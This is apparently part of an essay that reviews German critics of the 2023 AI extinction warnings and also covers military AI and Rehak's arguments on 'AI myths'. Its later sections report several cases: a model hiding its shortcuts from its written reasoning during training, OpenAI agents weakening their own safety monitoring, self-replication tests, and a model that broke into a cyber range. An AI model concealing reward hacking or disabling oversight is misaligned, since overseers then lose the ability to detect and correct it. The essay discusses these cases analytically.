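The Initiative Digitaler Humanismus, a Vienna-based group of researchers from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, published a statement on ChatGPT in March 2023. The group uses "digital humanism" to mean developing technology around human needs and democratic control. The statement, *ChatGPT* (2023), mentions neither extinction nor the open letter, so it makes none of the three claims about the warnings. But it contains much of what German critics later used.

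Its first part explains how language models predict words. It argues that because people normally speak in order to achieve something, they readily assume that anything producing language also has an aim. This is the ELIZA effect, though the paper doesn't use the term. It also says that the systems lack the ability to reason and form abstractions, a judgement on the models of early 2023 that no longer fits current ones.

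The second part concerns harm and power. It warns of mass-produced fraudulent emails, disinformation websites, tailor-made malware, deepfakes, and children who use the tool as a shortcut and never acquire the skills it replaces. It describes everyone using ChatGPT as a test subject in a huge field experiment to which they have not consented. Training such systems costs so much that only a few companies and governments can do it, and such economic power tends to become political power. The paper calls for regulation and for AI as a public good under democratic control.

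The Viennese authors saw a threat to the survival of liberal democracy, feared that the vision of digital humanism would be "brutally swept away", and thought the window for action was probably short. They also allowed that language models might cause "dramatic accidents" by mistake, with nobody clearly liable. Anyone who accepts these concerns cannot object to the extinction warnings merely for being urgent or speculative. The difference is that the Viennese authors saw the danger as coming from companies and governments, with machines as their means.

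### The Bundestag hearing of 24 May 2023

The Bundestag's committee on digital affairs held a public hearing on generative AI six days before the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The committee had sent the witnesses eighteen questions. In the tenth, it asked what they thought of the Future of Life Institute's letter, how far they shared its concerns and whether its demands were sensible. The others dealt with the AI Act, jobs, watermarks, the protection of minors, copyright, dependence on foreign models, and who bears the burden of discrimination and of AI's consumption of resources.

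This list is a small test of the distraction claim. Two months after the letter, at the height of its fame, one question in eighteen was about it. Nobody can know what the committee would have asked without the letter, and the list cannot show the effect of the May sentence, which it predates. Still, the letter did not push present harms off this agenda. The education committee had taken evidence on ChatGPT four weeks before, and in April the Bundestag's office for technology assessment had published a background paper, Steffen Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), which covered topics such as jobs, health, reliability and bias.

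The witnesses ranked the risks differently. In *Stellungnahme* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, named six subjects as most urgent in the short and medium term: data protection, discrimination, the quality of data and output, content moderation, environmental sustainability and civil liability. For the longer term he added labour market upheaval and the use of AI by malicious people, but he did not include extinction in either list.

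Hacker also criticised the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act for requiring developers to assess the risks of a model itself. He thought this would mean costly work on hypothetical risks, when regulators could instead address risks in specific uses of the model. He feared that only large firms could afford to comply and that the market would become even more concentrated. Critics who make the interest claim rely on the same mechanism when they argue that strict rules for powerful models protect the leading companies. But the draft Hacker criticised was about health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Compliance costs the same whether a law is meant to prevent discrimination or catastrophe, so the mechanism alone does not show that the extinction warnings served anyone's interests.

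Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry about concentration. She argued that if the law exempts the makers of general models, the small firms that build on those models will have to meet duties they cannot fulfil and will depend entirely on the makers. Her *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (Muller, 2023) also lists "uncontrollable autonomy" alongside data protection, disinformation, and the loss of skills and jobs. She reported that OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself autonomously and had found it ineffective, but noted that a reliable assessment needed more tests.

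Muller thought that newer experiments had already gone further. Programmers had built AutoGPT and BabyAGI on top of GPT-4, and these programs could take a single goal from a person, devise the necessary tasks and carry them out. They searched the internet, opened a Google account and wrote into a file without further help. BabyAGI also split a goal into parts and gave these to several GPT-4 instances at once, which Muller called a form of autonomous reproduction. This was an overstatement, because starting several instances of a model on its owner's computers only divides up the work. The feared ability is that a system could copy itself and keep itself running against its operators' wishes. Muller was right that the programs set their own intermediate tasks, and Bengio's argument depends on that step.

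In her evidence, Muller discussed the worry about control within a few lines of the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She asked for additional rules on both manipulation and machine autonomy. For at least one witness, concern about one kind of harm did not reduce concern about the other.

In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), Doris Weßels, professor of business informatics in Kiel, answered only questions 11 to 16 and so did not comment on the letter. She made none of the three claims. She worried that Germany might fall behind American and Chinese providers, that the AI Act might regulate too much, and that a few private companies might end up with a monopoly. She also saw new challenges for human control in agents like AutoGPT and discussed the "alignment" problem, but unlike Bengio, she meant the question of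 whose values decide which answers a chatbot may give. The BfDI, the federal commissioner for data protection, likewise discussed harm to people, from the use of their data in training to automated decisions about them, and wanted good data protection to reduce these risks so that everyone could benefit from the technology.

### Signatures from Germany

Thomas Spaeing, who chaired the BvD, the professional association of German data-protection officers, signed the open letter. Critics might expect data-protection officers to resent it, since they deal with present harms by checking how companies and public bodies handle personal data. In the BvD's *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023), dated 5 April, Spaeing complained that laboratories were racing to build AI systems without planning for society or means of testing and managing risk. In the English version, EFDPO's *6-month pause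 for AI development* (2023), these are systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", a phrase taken from the letter.

Spaeing welcomed the letter's proposals because safety protocols, audits and certification would give data-protection officers like him standard procedures to rely on when they advise a company that wants to use AI. Patients, customers, job applicants and employees could then trust that the company processes their data lawfully.

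Spaeing's signature is evidence against the general form of the distraction claim, because he used the attention the letter attracted to argue for protecting people's data. It is not evidence that he expected extinction, which the press release does not mention. His members would also gain work and standing from compulsory audits. If warnings are suspect when the people who give them may profit, Spaeing's is suspect too, as are those from many professions that ask for AI regulation.

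In April 2023, the former Baden-Württemberg data-protection commissioner Stefan Brink, the Cologne law professor Rolf Schwartmann and the European Parliament member Axel Voss wrote their own open letter, addressed to OpenAI. In *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT* (2023), they warned that careless use of the software was becoming a problem and asked how transparent the company's algorithms were. They held OpenAI responsible and asked it to answer for a product already in use.

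Like Spaeing, the Munich epidemiologist Matthias Wjst signed with reservations or for his own reasons. He wrote in *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023) that he had signed too, "although some other people may have signed for other reasons". The number of signatures is therefore a much better measure of how many people wanted a pause than of how many feared human extinction.

### Simon's objection to Altman

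Judith Simon, professor of ethics in information technology at Hamburg and a member of the German Ethics Council, knew some of the early signatories of the March letter from joint research. In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* ("AI Is a Very Conservative Instrument"), an interview in the November/December 2023 issue of *Internationale Politik*, she said she was very torn about the letter. Her first impulse had been that a pause would be good, whether or not it was realistic, because the development was overrunning everyone, including her.

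She was put off by the scenario in which AI takes over the world. She did not share it, and she thought that many signatories did not either but wanted to send a signal about privacy, bias and discrimination. She also distrusted some of the names, above all Musk, who was pursuing his own AI project and had "certain interests". She made the hype claim about one part of the letter, without arguing for it, and the interest claim about one signatory.

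Simon had no such doubts about the second text. She called it absurd and nothing but a great annoyance, because the people who had put ChatGPT on the market were acting as if they had nothing to do with it. She said Altman had signed a call for a moratorium and suddenly behaved as though AI were a force of nature rather than a product of his own company, for which he was responsible.

Simon's criticism is partly wrong. She and her interviewers described the May text as a call for a moratorium, and the interviewers spoke of suspending training for at least six months, but Altman signed no such call. As Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reported at the time, he signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which did not ask for a pause. He was therefore not guilty of the hypocrisy of demanding a halt while selling the product, since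 his signature committed him to nothing. Her complaint about responsibility still holds, because the sentence names nobody who is building AI, and the lack of any commitment if anything strengthens it. Altman had, however, acknowledged his own industry's role two weeks earlier, when he told a US Senate committee that it might cause significant harm to the world.

Simon argued instead for regulating those who develop and use AI, rather than AI itself, with penalties high enough to hurt. She was less afraid of AI developing on its own than of companies releasing immature technology for commercial reasons and leaving others to deal with the consequences. She saw the greatest danger in systems that judge creditworthiness or predict crime from old data and so perpetuate past injustice. Her position is compatible with the extinction warnings, and in most accounts of how humans might lose control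 of AI, a company that releases dangerous systems too early is also at fault.

The interest claim rests on the fact that some of those warning about AI also make it, but not everyone in Germany interpreted that fact as Simon did. A contributor to the political monthly Blätter was struck that the March letter came from AI experts rather than the usual critics in the humanities. The contributor was disturbed that Hinton thought people could become the slaves of their own creation, and even more disturbed that OpenAI did not rule it out.

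## FIfF's magazine on extinction, war and power, 2023 to 2026

Stefan Hügel, who chairs FIfF, gave two rather different opinions of the extinction warnings in *Wissenschaft für den Frieden*, the issue of the quarterly FIfF-Kommunikation published in December 2023. In the opening letter to members, he and Rainer Rehak called the one-sentence statement of May 2023 a clever diversion. In an article a few pages later, Hügel wrote that it would probably be unwise to ignore the possibility that AI might displace people. The issue also contains an argument by Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski that machines cannot displace humanity, and a history of military AI that does not mention the warnings.

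The letter's title, "Kriegstüchtig" ("Fit for War"), is Defence Minister Boris Pistorius's word for what Germany must become. Hügel and Rehak quoted the sentence about extinction, named six signatories, including Altman, Hinton and Bengio, and accused them of cleverly drawing attention away from the actual dangers of AI. They listed nine: upheaval in the labour market, exploitative data work in the global South, the growing power of a few firms, personalised surveillance, machine-made spam and fraud, the commercial appropriation of online culture, dependence on oligopolies, careless use in welfare systems, and "nudging", or using small prompts to steer what people do.

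The word "cleverly" (*geschickt*) turns the distraction claim into a claim about motive, but Hügel and Rehak offer no evidence of what Hinton and Bengio intended. They also do not show that any of the nine dangers received less attention after May 2023. Their list omits military AI, although most of the letter is about war. They move from nudging to war by suggesting that politicians' constant talk of fitness for war may itself be a series of small pushes towards accepting rearmament.

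### Fuchs-Kittowski on what machines cannot create

Fuchs-Kittowski, born in 1934, taught information processing at the Humboldt University in East Berlin and was a friend of Weizenbaum. They met in 1979 at a conference near Vienna, where Fuchs-Kittowski invited Weizenbaum to speak at the university. Weizenbaum replied that this would give him satisfaction, because as a Jewish boy in Berlin he had always had to creep past the university.

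Fuchs-Kittowski granted that ChatGPT displays the enormous power of technical "superintelligence", but denied that it could disempower people or displace humanity. He argued that information has a structure, a meaning and a use, and that computers process only the structure. In his view, meaning arises when someone interprets the structure while dealing with the world, so a computer that rearranges data adds nothing fundamentally new to what people put in. He concluded that AI systems cannot think creatively or produce truly new knowledge, and therefore cannot displace humanity.

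He illustrated the step from structure to meaning with a hen. Suppose a brilliant molecular biologist who knows nothing about the molecular biology of birds gets a hen's complete DNA sequence and works out every gene, every protein and all their interactions. The biologist still cannot picture the hen or its life, because the sequence does not contain the interplay of parts that makes a living animal.

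The example is good, but it supports less than Fuchs-Kittowski wanted. Elsewhere in the same issue, Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye noted that Google's DeepMind had solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. This was new knowledge by ordinary standards, and AI systems have produced much more since. Fuchs-Kittowski could reply that a protein's shape is still only structure, since the biologist in his example knows all the shapes too. But then "new knowledge" means knowledge that has meaning for a conscious being, and the argument doesn't settle whether AI could displace people. It gives a reason to think people are irreplaceable as makers of meaning, but it doesn't show that they are safe, since someone could use a system that understands nothing to design a pathogen.

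In *Against the Mind of a Mindless Age, the Power of Computers*, a lecture for his ninetieth birthday, Fuchs-Kittowski (2025) made the charge a moral one by counting the assumption that computers "can or should" replace humans as part of contemporary anti-humanism. But believing that computers can replace humans is different from believing that they should. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Weizenbaum had attacked, thought computers could supersede human society and, according to Fuchs-Kittowski, promoted the idea. The people who signed the May 2023 statement also thought that something like this could happen, but they wanted to prevent it, so sharing Moravec's prediction does not make them anti-humanists.

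Fuchs-Kittowski does not object to warnings of human extinction. In the same lecture he endorsed the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that nuclear weapons threatened "universal death". In 2023 he praised Weizenbaum, who could fill a church in Zurich with more than a thousand listeners. He wrote that an expert can mobilise so many people only by considering all terrible developments possible in principle and warning of them emphatically. This also fairly describes what Hinton and Bengio were doing that year.

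### How far Hügel accepts the warnings

Hügel's article on the opportunities and risks of AI first appeared in *vorgänge*, the journal of the Humanistische Union, a civil-rights association that he also chairs. In *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar* ("My life will be quite wonderful", a line from a pop song), Hügel reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's forecast that computers might surpass human intelligence within a hundred years. Hawking feared that an AI better than people at building AI would keep improving itself and leave them behind. Hügel wrote that one may dismiss this as alarmist, but that it would probably be unwise to ignore it. He applied the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. He added that people would have to follow this rule before they lose control of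 the development.

Hügel also reported a warning that a laboratory might cross thresholds without noticing. He attributed it to Time magazine, but it comes from a guest article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who thought the six-month pause far too weak and wanted to shut AI development down. Hügel endorsed neither that demand nor the pause. He doubted that language models could lead to AGI, and left open whether critics or alarmists were judging the risks correctly.

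Hügel's evidence for a machine turning against people is weak. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had tricked Microsoft's Bing Chat into revealing its internal rules. When later asked about him, the chatbot called him an enemy who would have to bear the consequences. Hügel wondered whether this was a primitive form of self-awareness, and suggested that the chatbot had put its own continued existence above the user's. But Bing Chat could find reports of the trick on the web, and a program that continues text plausibly will easily produce an offended reply. Weizenbaum had seen people react in a similar way to his chatbot ELIZA. Hügel himself had explained a few pages earlier that such models only appear to understand.

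Most of the article covers concrete risks, for which the evidence is much firmer. It includes two cases that did not require advanced AI. In the Netherlands, the authorities used software to look for fraud in childcare benefits and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials demanded repayments, some in six figures, from families who had done nothing wrong. Some of the victims killed themselves, and the government resigned. In Austria, critics accused the employment service's algorithm of rating women's chances of finding work lower than men's.

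Hügel concluded that the risks to civil rights and data protection are reason enough to act, without any need to consider powerful machines replacing people. He wanted an early-warning system for AI and did not want to leave it to a few large platforms. He accepted that displacement was possible but did not rely on it, and he accused no one of diversion in the article. This position is more careful than the one in his letter with Rehak. Its weak point is the word "enough", because laws against biased scoring, though justified whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, would do little to control a system that pursues unintended goals. An early-warning system could help with that only if its operators looked for such goals.

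### A critique of promises

Markus Reinisch, a schoolteacher in Bavaria who writes about digital technology, criticized the opposite exaggeration. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), he argued that people have lost faith in progress during years of crisis and that technology companies fill the gap with stories of how AI will make the world happy. In these stories, he wrote, progress depends on removing regulation and institutions that stand in the way. He argued instead that people can shape the future and that it cannot be calculated from old data.

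Reinisch did not discuss the extinction warnings. He came closest when he borrowed a phrase from Rehak, whose essay the magazine had reprinted, to complain that dramatic contrasts of "man against machine" do not make the debate more objective. He also mistakenly traced the commercial outlook of firms like OpenAI to the "longtermism" of the journalist Chris Anderson in 2004. Anderson's idea was the "long tail", the many niche products that internet shops can sell in small numbers. Longtermism is the ethical view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

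The sales talk he describes is cheerful, unlike the extinction warnings. A company that wants no regulation takes a risk when its chief executive compares its product with nuclear war. Companies may still profit from both kinds of talk, but anyone who argues this has to explain how they fit together.

### Military AI from 1983 to ChatGPT

Kreowski, a retired professor of theoretical computer science in Bremen and member of FIfF's board, has written most about AI and war. He and Lye, a Bremen computer scientist, began their history of military AI with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the US Defense Department launched in 1983 with almost half a billion dollars. The department wanted a voice assistant for pilots, a battle-management system for the navy and self-driving vehicles for the army. Programmers were to write thousands of rules by hand, about 5,000 for the vehicles alone. The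 computers were too weak, and the department cut the ten-year programme short. Kreowski and Lye observed that all three kinds of system existed forty years later.

They called AI a largely civilian field until 1983. This is true of its declared aims but less true of its funding, since the US Defense Department had already helped pay for ELIZA.

Kreowski and Lye saw full autonomy as the next step for armed drones, with the on-board system also deciding when to fire. They described this step as technically a software update, which manufacturers may already have built into some drones without switching it on. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have for decades had modes that can detect and attack incoming threats without human approval. In August 2020 a program beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated combat between F-16 fighters (Kreowski and Lye credit DeepMind, but the winner came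 from a small American firm, Heron Systems). Less than three years later, such programs were steering a real F-16. The German army's planners had already sketched a scenario with up to 15,000 autonomous aircraft in swarms.

Kreowski and Lye did not rank these dangers against extinction. They mentioned fears of new biological and chemical weapons and concluded that the military side of AI must stay in view. Kreowski made the comparison two years later, in FIfF-Kommunikation's *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025). He called the May 2023 sentence extremely drastic and noted that company heads had signed it. He objected that neither it nor the March open letter explains how AI systems would come to plan and act on their own initiative, or how they would gain control of the means of power and destruction. He suspected that the warnings were meant to divert attention from the real problems.

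Kreowski acknowledged that this was a suspicion. His objection to the two short texts is mostly right, although he wrongly described the March letter as a warning that AI could exterminate humanity, which was at most a small part of it. But he did not consider the longer texts. In May 2023, Bengio had explained how a system might start to set its own goals. A few weeks later, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats an arms race in military AI as one of the main dangers.

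The rest of Kreowski's article largely answers his question about the means of destruction. He reported that the Pentagon now uses the Maven Smart System worldwide, a program from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sources into one picture for military planning. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded a company to develop fully autonomous drones. In early 2025 the Pentagon started Thunderforge, a project to speed up commanders' planning with language models. If AI systems ever control weapons on a large scale, it will probably be because armed forces gave them that control. His other question, about initiative, remains to be answered by experiments on what trained systems do.

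Kreowski's worst example of present use is Lavender, a system with which the Israeli army identified tens of thousands of suspected Hamas members in Gaza. He wrote that the army accepted up to 100 further deaths for a target. The investigation he relied on, by the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*, gave a figure of that order for senior commanders and 15 or 20 for ordinary fighters. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants.

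Kreowski's most original point is that hype about AI is itself a cause of danger. Armies may buy AI systems that cannot do what their makers promise, with possibly fatal results, and the danger of war rises if one side merely believes that AI has made it superior. He expected China and Russia to follow and the arms race to continue. The point is original because the claim that AI is overhyped usually serves to reassure people that they have less to fear from it.

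### FIfF's demands

In the memorandum for its fortieth anniversary in 2024, FIfF made demands that go beyond those in any single author's article. It called for a ban on lethal drones, autonomous weapons and offensive cyberweapons, an end to the further development of military surveillance and decision-support systems, and a moratorium on AI in military systems. It also wanted AI-assisted "targeted" killing classified as a war crime. Unlike the pause proposed in March 2023, the moratorium has no end date, but it covers only military use.

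FIfF also warned, without giving evidence, that people could misuse generative AI to produce lethal biological weapons. This is close to Bengio's worry about deliberate misuse. The warning makes sense only if language models can do more than produce plausible text. The memorandum lists as contacts Hügel, Kreowski and Rehak, who treated the extinction warnings as a diversion in the 2023 letter and the 2025 article.

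### The strikes on Iran and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Maven, one of the projects Kreowski had listed as worrying, was used in the large war that followed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every minute and a half on average. Many people and units work at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

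Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

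So it is not established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether it displayed old information that people had entered, or whether somebody checked the result and approved it anyway. The difference matters for Kreowski's argument. Armies have hit the wrong building because of old data without AI. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials blamed outdated maps. If the Minab strike was an error of that kind, AI may have contributed by speeding up the process, which left less time for someone to notice. If officers trusted a machine's recommendation over a colleague's warning, the case would be much closer to what Hügel described in 2023, when he asked how a person with very little time could do more than confirm the machine's suggestion, and how that person could later justify having overruled it.

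The case already supports FIfF's position on responsibility. The company that built the system, the company that reportedly supplied the model and the government that ordered the strikes have not publicly explained what happened. The government remains answerable under the laws of war whatever the software did, but without its findings outsiders cannot tell which mistake to prevent next time. Hügel condemned the attack on Iran in his letter to members in the March 2026 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, citing many experts who considered it illegal, but did not discuss AI's role.

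Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023. A critic can reasonably ask why someone who considers AI a danger on the scale of nuclear war supplies it to armed forces. He might answer that a democracy needs the best tools. But if an AI system helps to kill children by mistake, that is not evidence that a more capable one would be harmless.

### Military AI as a route to catastrophe

Before ChatGPT, FIfF's magazine had already described how military AI could lead to the death of a large part of humanity. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen*, Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) renewed the warning that a computer error could start a nuclear war. That warning had helped bring about FIfF's founding, as the magazine's editors recalled (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2021). Bläsius and Siekmann expected a new arms race to shorten the few minutes people have to judge an alarm. Armed forces therefore want to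 leave more of the assessment to automatic systems.

Hügel gave the standard example of a person who prevented nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged, on his own responsibility, that a reported American missile attack was a false alarm. Hügel wrote that one can only speculate about how an automated system would have reacted. Another reason to doubt such systems is that nobody has data from real nuclear attacks on which to train a machine-learning program to recognise one.

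This route needs neither AGI nor a machine with its own goals, only a fallible program given great power. So none of FIfF's published objections to the extinction warnings refutes it, including the claim that machines have no consciousness, creativity or will. It also differs from Bengio's argument about unintended goals, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. But both dangers arise when competitors who fear falling behind, whether armies or laboratories, give machines more authority than they have tested them for. The March 2023 letter described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race".

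Military AI does count against the extinction warnings in one respect. If it is the most likely way for AI to cause a disaster, treaties on weapons and nuclear command deserve higher priority among the remedies than they received in the open letter, which concentrated on the training of large models. Kreowski would be right to complain if politicians took up the warnings but exempted the armed forces from the resulting rules. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

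A moratorium on military AI alone would also leave a gap, however. Maven reportedly used a general-purpose model that a company had trained for all kinds of customers, and Kreowski noted that generative AI had begun as a civilian, commercial project. Under Weizenbaum's rule that computer scientists must expect the military to use whatever they build, concern about the weapons that FIfF wants to ban therefore extends to the laboratories that the March 2023 letter wanted to pause.

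## The Weizenbaum Institute and Rainer Rehak's case against AI myths, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, Rainer Rehak and Stefan Hügel told FIfF's members that the one-sentence extinction statement was a clever diversion. That month Rehak also published a long essay, *Zwischen Macht und Mythos*, which did not make that accusation. It appeared on Soziopolis, a German social science website, and FIfF reprinted it in 2024. In June 2025 Rehak presented an expanded English version in Athens at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and he posted it as a preprint in January 2026. It is the most detailed argument for the hype claim in the German debate.

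### What Rehak wrote about extinction

Rehak mentions human extinction once, in his conclusion, where he writes that people should expect it no more than salvation by a good AI. He cites the two warnings of 2023 only in his notes, listing the March letter under Elon Musk's name and the May statement under Geoffrey Hinton's. He does not discuss the measures the letter proposed, and none of his 69 notes cites a longer argument for the danger, such as the one Yoshua Bengio had published that spring. Most of the essay is about promises made for AI, such as that it decides neutrally, that it will end world hunger, or that everyone will soon have a say in it.

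His verdict on extinction therefore depends on what he shows about other matters, and it includes a step he does not defend. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) describes the feared superintelligence as "uncontrollable, thus evil". But a machine can be uncontrollable without being evil, as a burning oil well is, and Bengio's argument requires only that it be uncontrollable. Rehak's verdict that people should not expect extinction also means only that extinction is unlikely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk at above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026. Someone who holds that view does not expect extinction either, but still has good reason to work against it.

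Rehak only hints at business motives. In German he wrote that people keep discussing AGI partly because of companies' commercial motives and partly because of films such as *Terminator* and *Her*. In English he softened the first part to "might be related". He explains who gains from the fear of job losses, but not who gains from the fear of extinction. He argues that as long as people see AI as a force of nature that will cause mass unemployment, the sellers of AI profit, and so do employers when frightened workers accept low wages.

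In his last sentence, he also asks whether the focus on gigantic, overcomplicated AI systems distracts from what a good life for all would require. He is criticizing the race to build ever larger models. The Future of Life Institute had called for a halt to that race in March 2023, but for different reasons.

Rehak is most critical of stories of "human versus machine", which he says belong in science fiction and hide questions of power. In the next paragraph he concedes that people must keep an eye on the complexity and controllability of AI systems. He thinks the methods and rules for this have existed for a long time, citing an article on data protection, and that only the political will is lacking.

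### "Zeitgeist AI" and two kinds of machine

Rehak first clarifies what "AI" means. He uses the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the loose usage in which the word can refer to statistics, apps, robots or the internet as a whole. He cites a 2022 report to the Bundestag, according to which German authorities often described projects as AI-based when they ran on conventional software. The criticism is useful because, when one word covers both a table-reservation system and a superintelligence, success with the first can make predictions about the second seem more credible. The May sentence is open to this criticism because it refers only to "AI", whereas in the March letter the Future of Life Institute specified systems more powerful than GPT-4.

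He also divides AI in the proper sense into domain-specific systems and AGI. Domain-specific systems serve one area of work and are useless outside it. A program that controls a data centre's cooling cannot put together a playlist, and a chess program cannot generate pictures. AGI would think abstractly and, by his definition, also have consciousness and emotions. Rehak writes that all existing systems, including large language models, are "undoubtedly" domain-specific.

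Rehak counts any system without consciousness as domain-specific, however wide its range of abilities. His classification therefore has no place for a system that can do most intellectual work but feels nothing. He also mixes consciousness with ability when he states that there is no solid sign anyone could build AGI on current computers. His source is a news report in *Nature* about a dispute over a theory of consciousness, which has no bearing on whether a computer can design a drug or break into a network.

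Rehak adds that researchers have kept changing the goal, from beating the world chess champion to producing text. He lists this among the field's disappointments, but researchers changed the goal because machines had reached it.

### Are current systems still narrow?

The English version has a separate passage on the phrase "general purpose", which Rehak calls a greatly misleading marketing term. He grants that language models may help with entertainment, artistic inspiration, programming and the mass production of spam. He rejects the term mainly because a model always returns some answer, and it takes a person who knows the context to tell whether the answer is any good.

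Developments in 2026 contradicted the claim that AI is narrow. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute noted that the task was easier because nobody was defending the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error had given it extra access at the start. Even so, a model that does original work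 in graph theory and computer intrusion doesn't resemble a cooling controller. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires choosing hundreds of steps that no user has spelled out.

Rehak's point about judgement holds up better. Khanna and his colleagues still had to verify the ideas, simplify them and write them up clearly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who side with neither the prophets nor the deniers, observed a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. A mathematical proof is the extreme case of a checkable result. A city council that asks a model how to make the town more liveable has no such test, and Rehak is right that it must first debate what "liveable" means. But breaking into a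 computer is also a checkable task, so the fact that AI improves fastest on such tasks gives little reassurance to anyone worried about misuse.

### Can a machine find anything new?

Rehak describes a language model's output as a statistical recombination of its input texts, in effect variations on an average text. He argues that the model is good at form because its makers optimise for form, and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". Truth, he says, is not a criterion for its answers and cannot easily become one. Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski had reached a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds in the same month, arguing in FIfF's magazine that computers cannot produce truly new knowledge.

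In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper on two problems that computer scientists use to judge how hard other problems are. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The number of steps in the obvious methods grows with the square of the list's length, and researchers had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. For the second problem, finding the shortest routes between all points of a network, it lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. These savings have no practical use, but they refute two assumptions on which other scientists had built many results. According to Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

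No earlier text contained this proof. An average of what experts had written would have repeated the assumption that the proof refutes. Truth also became a criterion, because developers learned to train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Sophie Huiberts reported in November 2026 that the proof checker Lean had verified the AI's disproof of another famous conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-sided bodies.

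Fuchs-Kittowski could answer that a theorem is already contained in its axioms, so a machine that finds it adds nothing fundamentally new. By that standard, though, no human mathematician has ever created anything either. He could also answer that people chose the question and understand why it matters. That is a real difference between a mathematician and the model, but it does not limit what the model can find. The Weizenbaum Institute's 2024 brochure on AI at least left the question open. It reports that critics think generative AI only reproduces what is known, while others reply that people are not so different.

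### Design decisions and behaviour nobody designed

Rehak writes that a computer program returns the same output for the same input, and that where ChatGPT does not, its developers have deliberately built in chance. As long as no AGI exists, he argues, the results of AI systems come mainly from design decisions, along with chance and error. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, and he takes this as confirmation that it is a tool.

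This is hard to fault as a statement about responsibility, but it conflicts, as a statement about what developers know, with an explanation Rehak gives in the German version and omits from the English one. In machine learning, he writes there, a program automatically changes its own settings over many examples until the results are good enough. How it then arrives at a result is secondary, and people cannot easily trace it. The developers choose the examples and the measure of success, but not the method the network ends up with.

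*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote about shortcuts 61 per cent less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Rehak can fairly say that the penalty was a human mistake. But the makers were correcting their tool, as he expects makers to do, and the correction hid the fault instead of removing it.

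In the same month OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Nobody at OpenAI had decided that agents should do this. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, from ABC News, reports that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

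Rehak acknowledges that complex systems can surprise their operators. He mentions the stock-market crashes caused by high-speed trading programs, which he attributes to complex randomness or error, not to any intention on the machines' part. He is right, but the example is an odd one for calming people down, because programs without intentions can still do serious harm. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost about 440 million dollars in 45 minutes because it could not stop a faulty program in time.

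### Can a machine lie?

According to Rehak, current AI systems can neither lie nor con anyone, because a liar must know the truth and deliberately depart from it, and a con artist must know who they are and pretend to be someone else. Strategic manipulation would require at least an internal state, a motivation and a model of the other person, and he finds none of these in a purely formal process. He concludes that complaints about a false statement must go to the company that runs the system.

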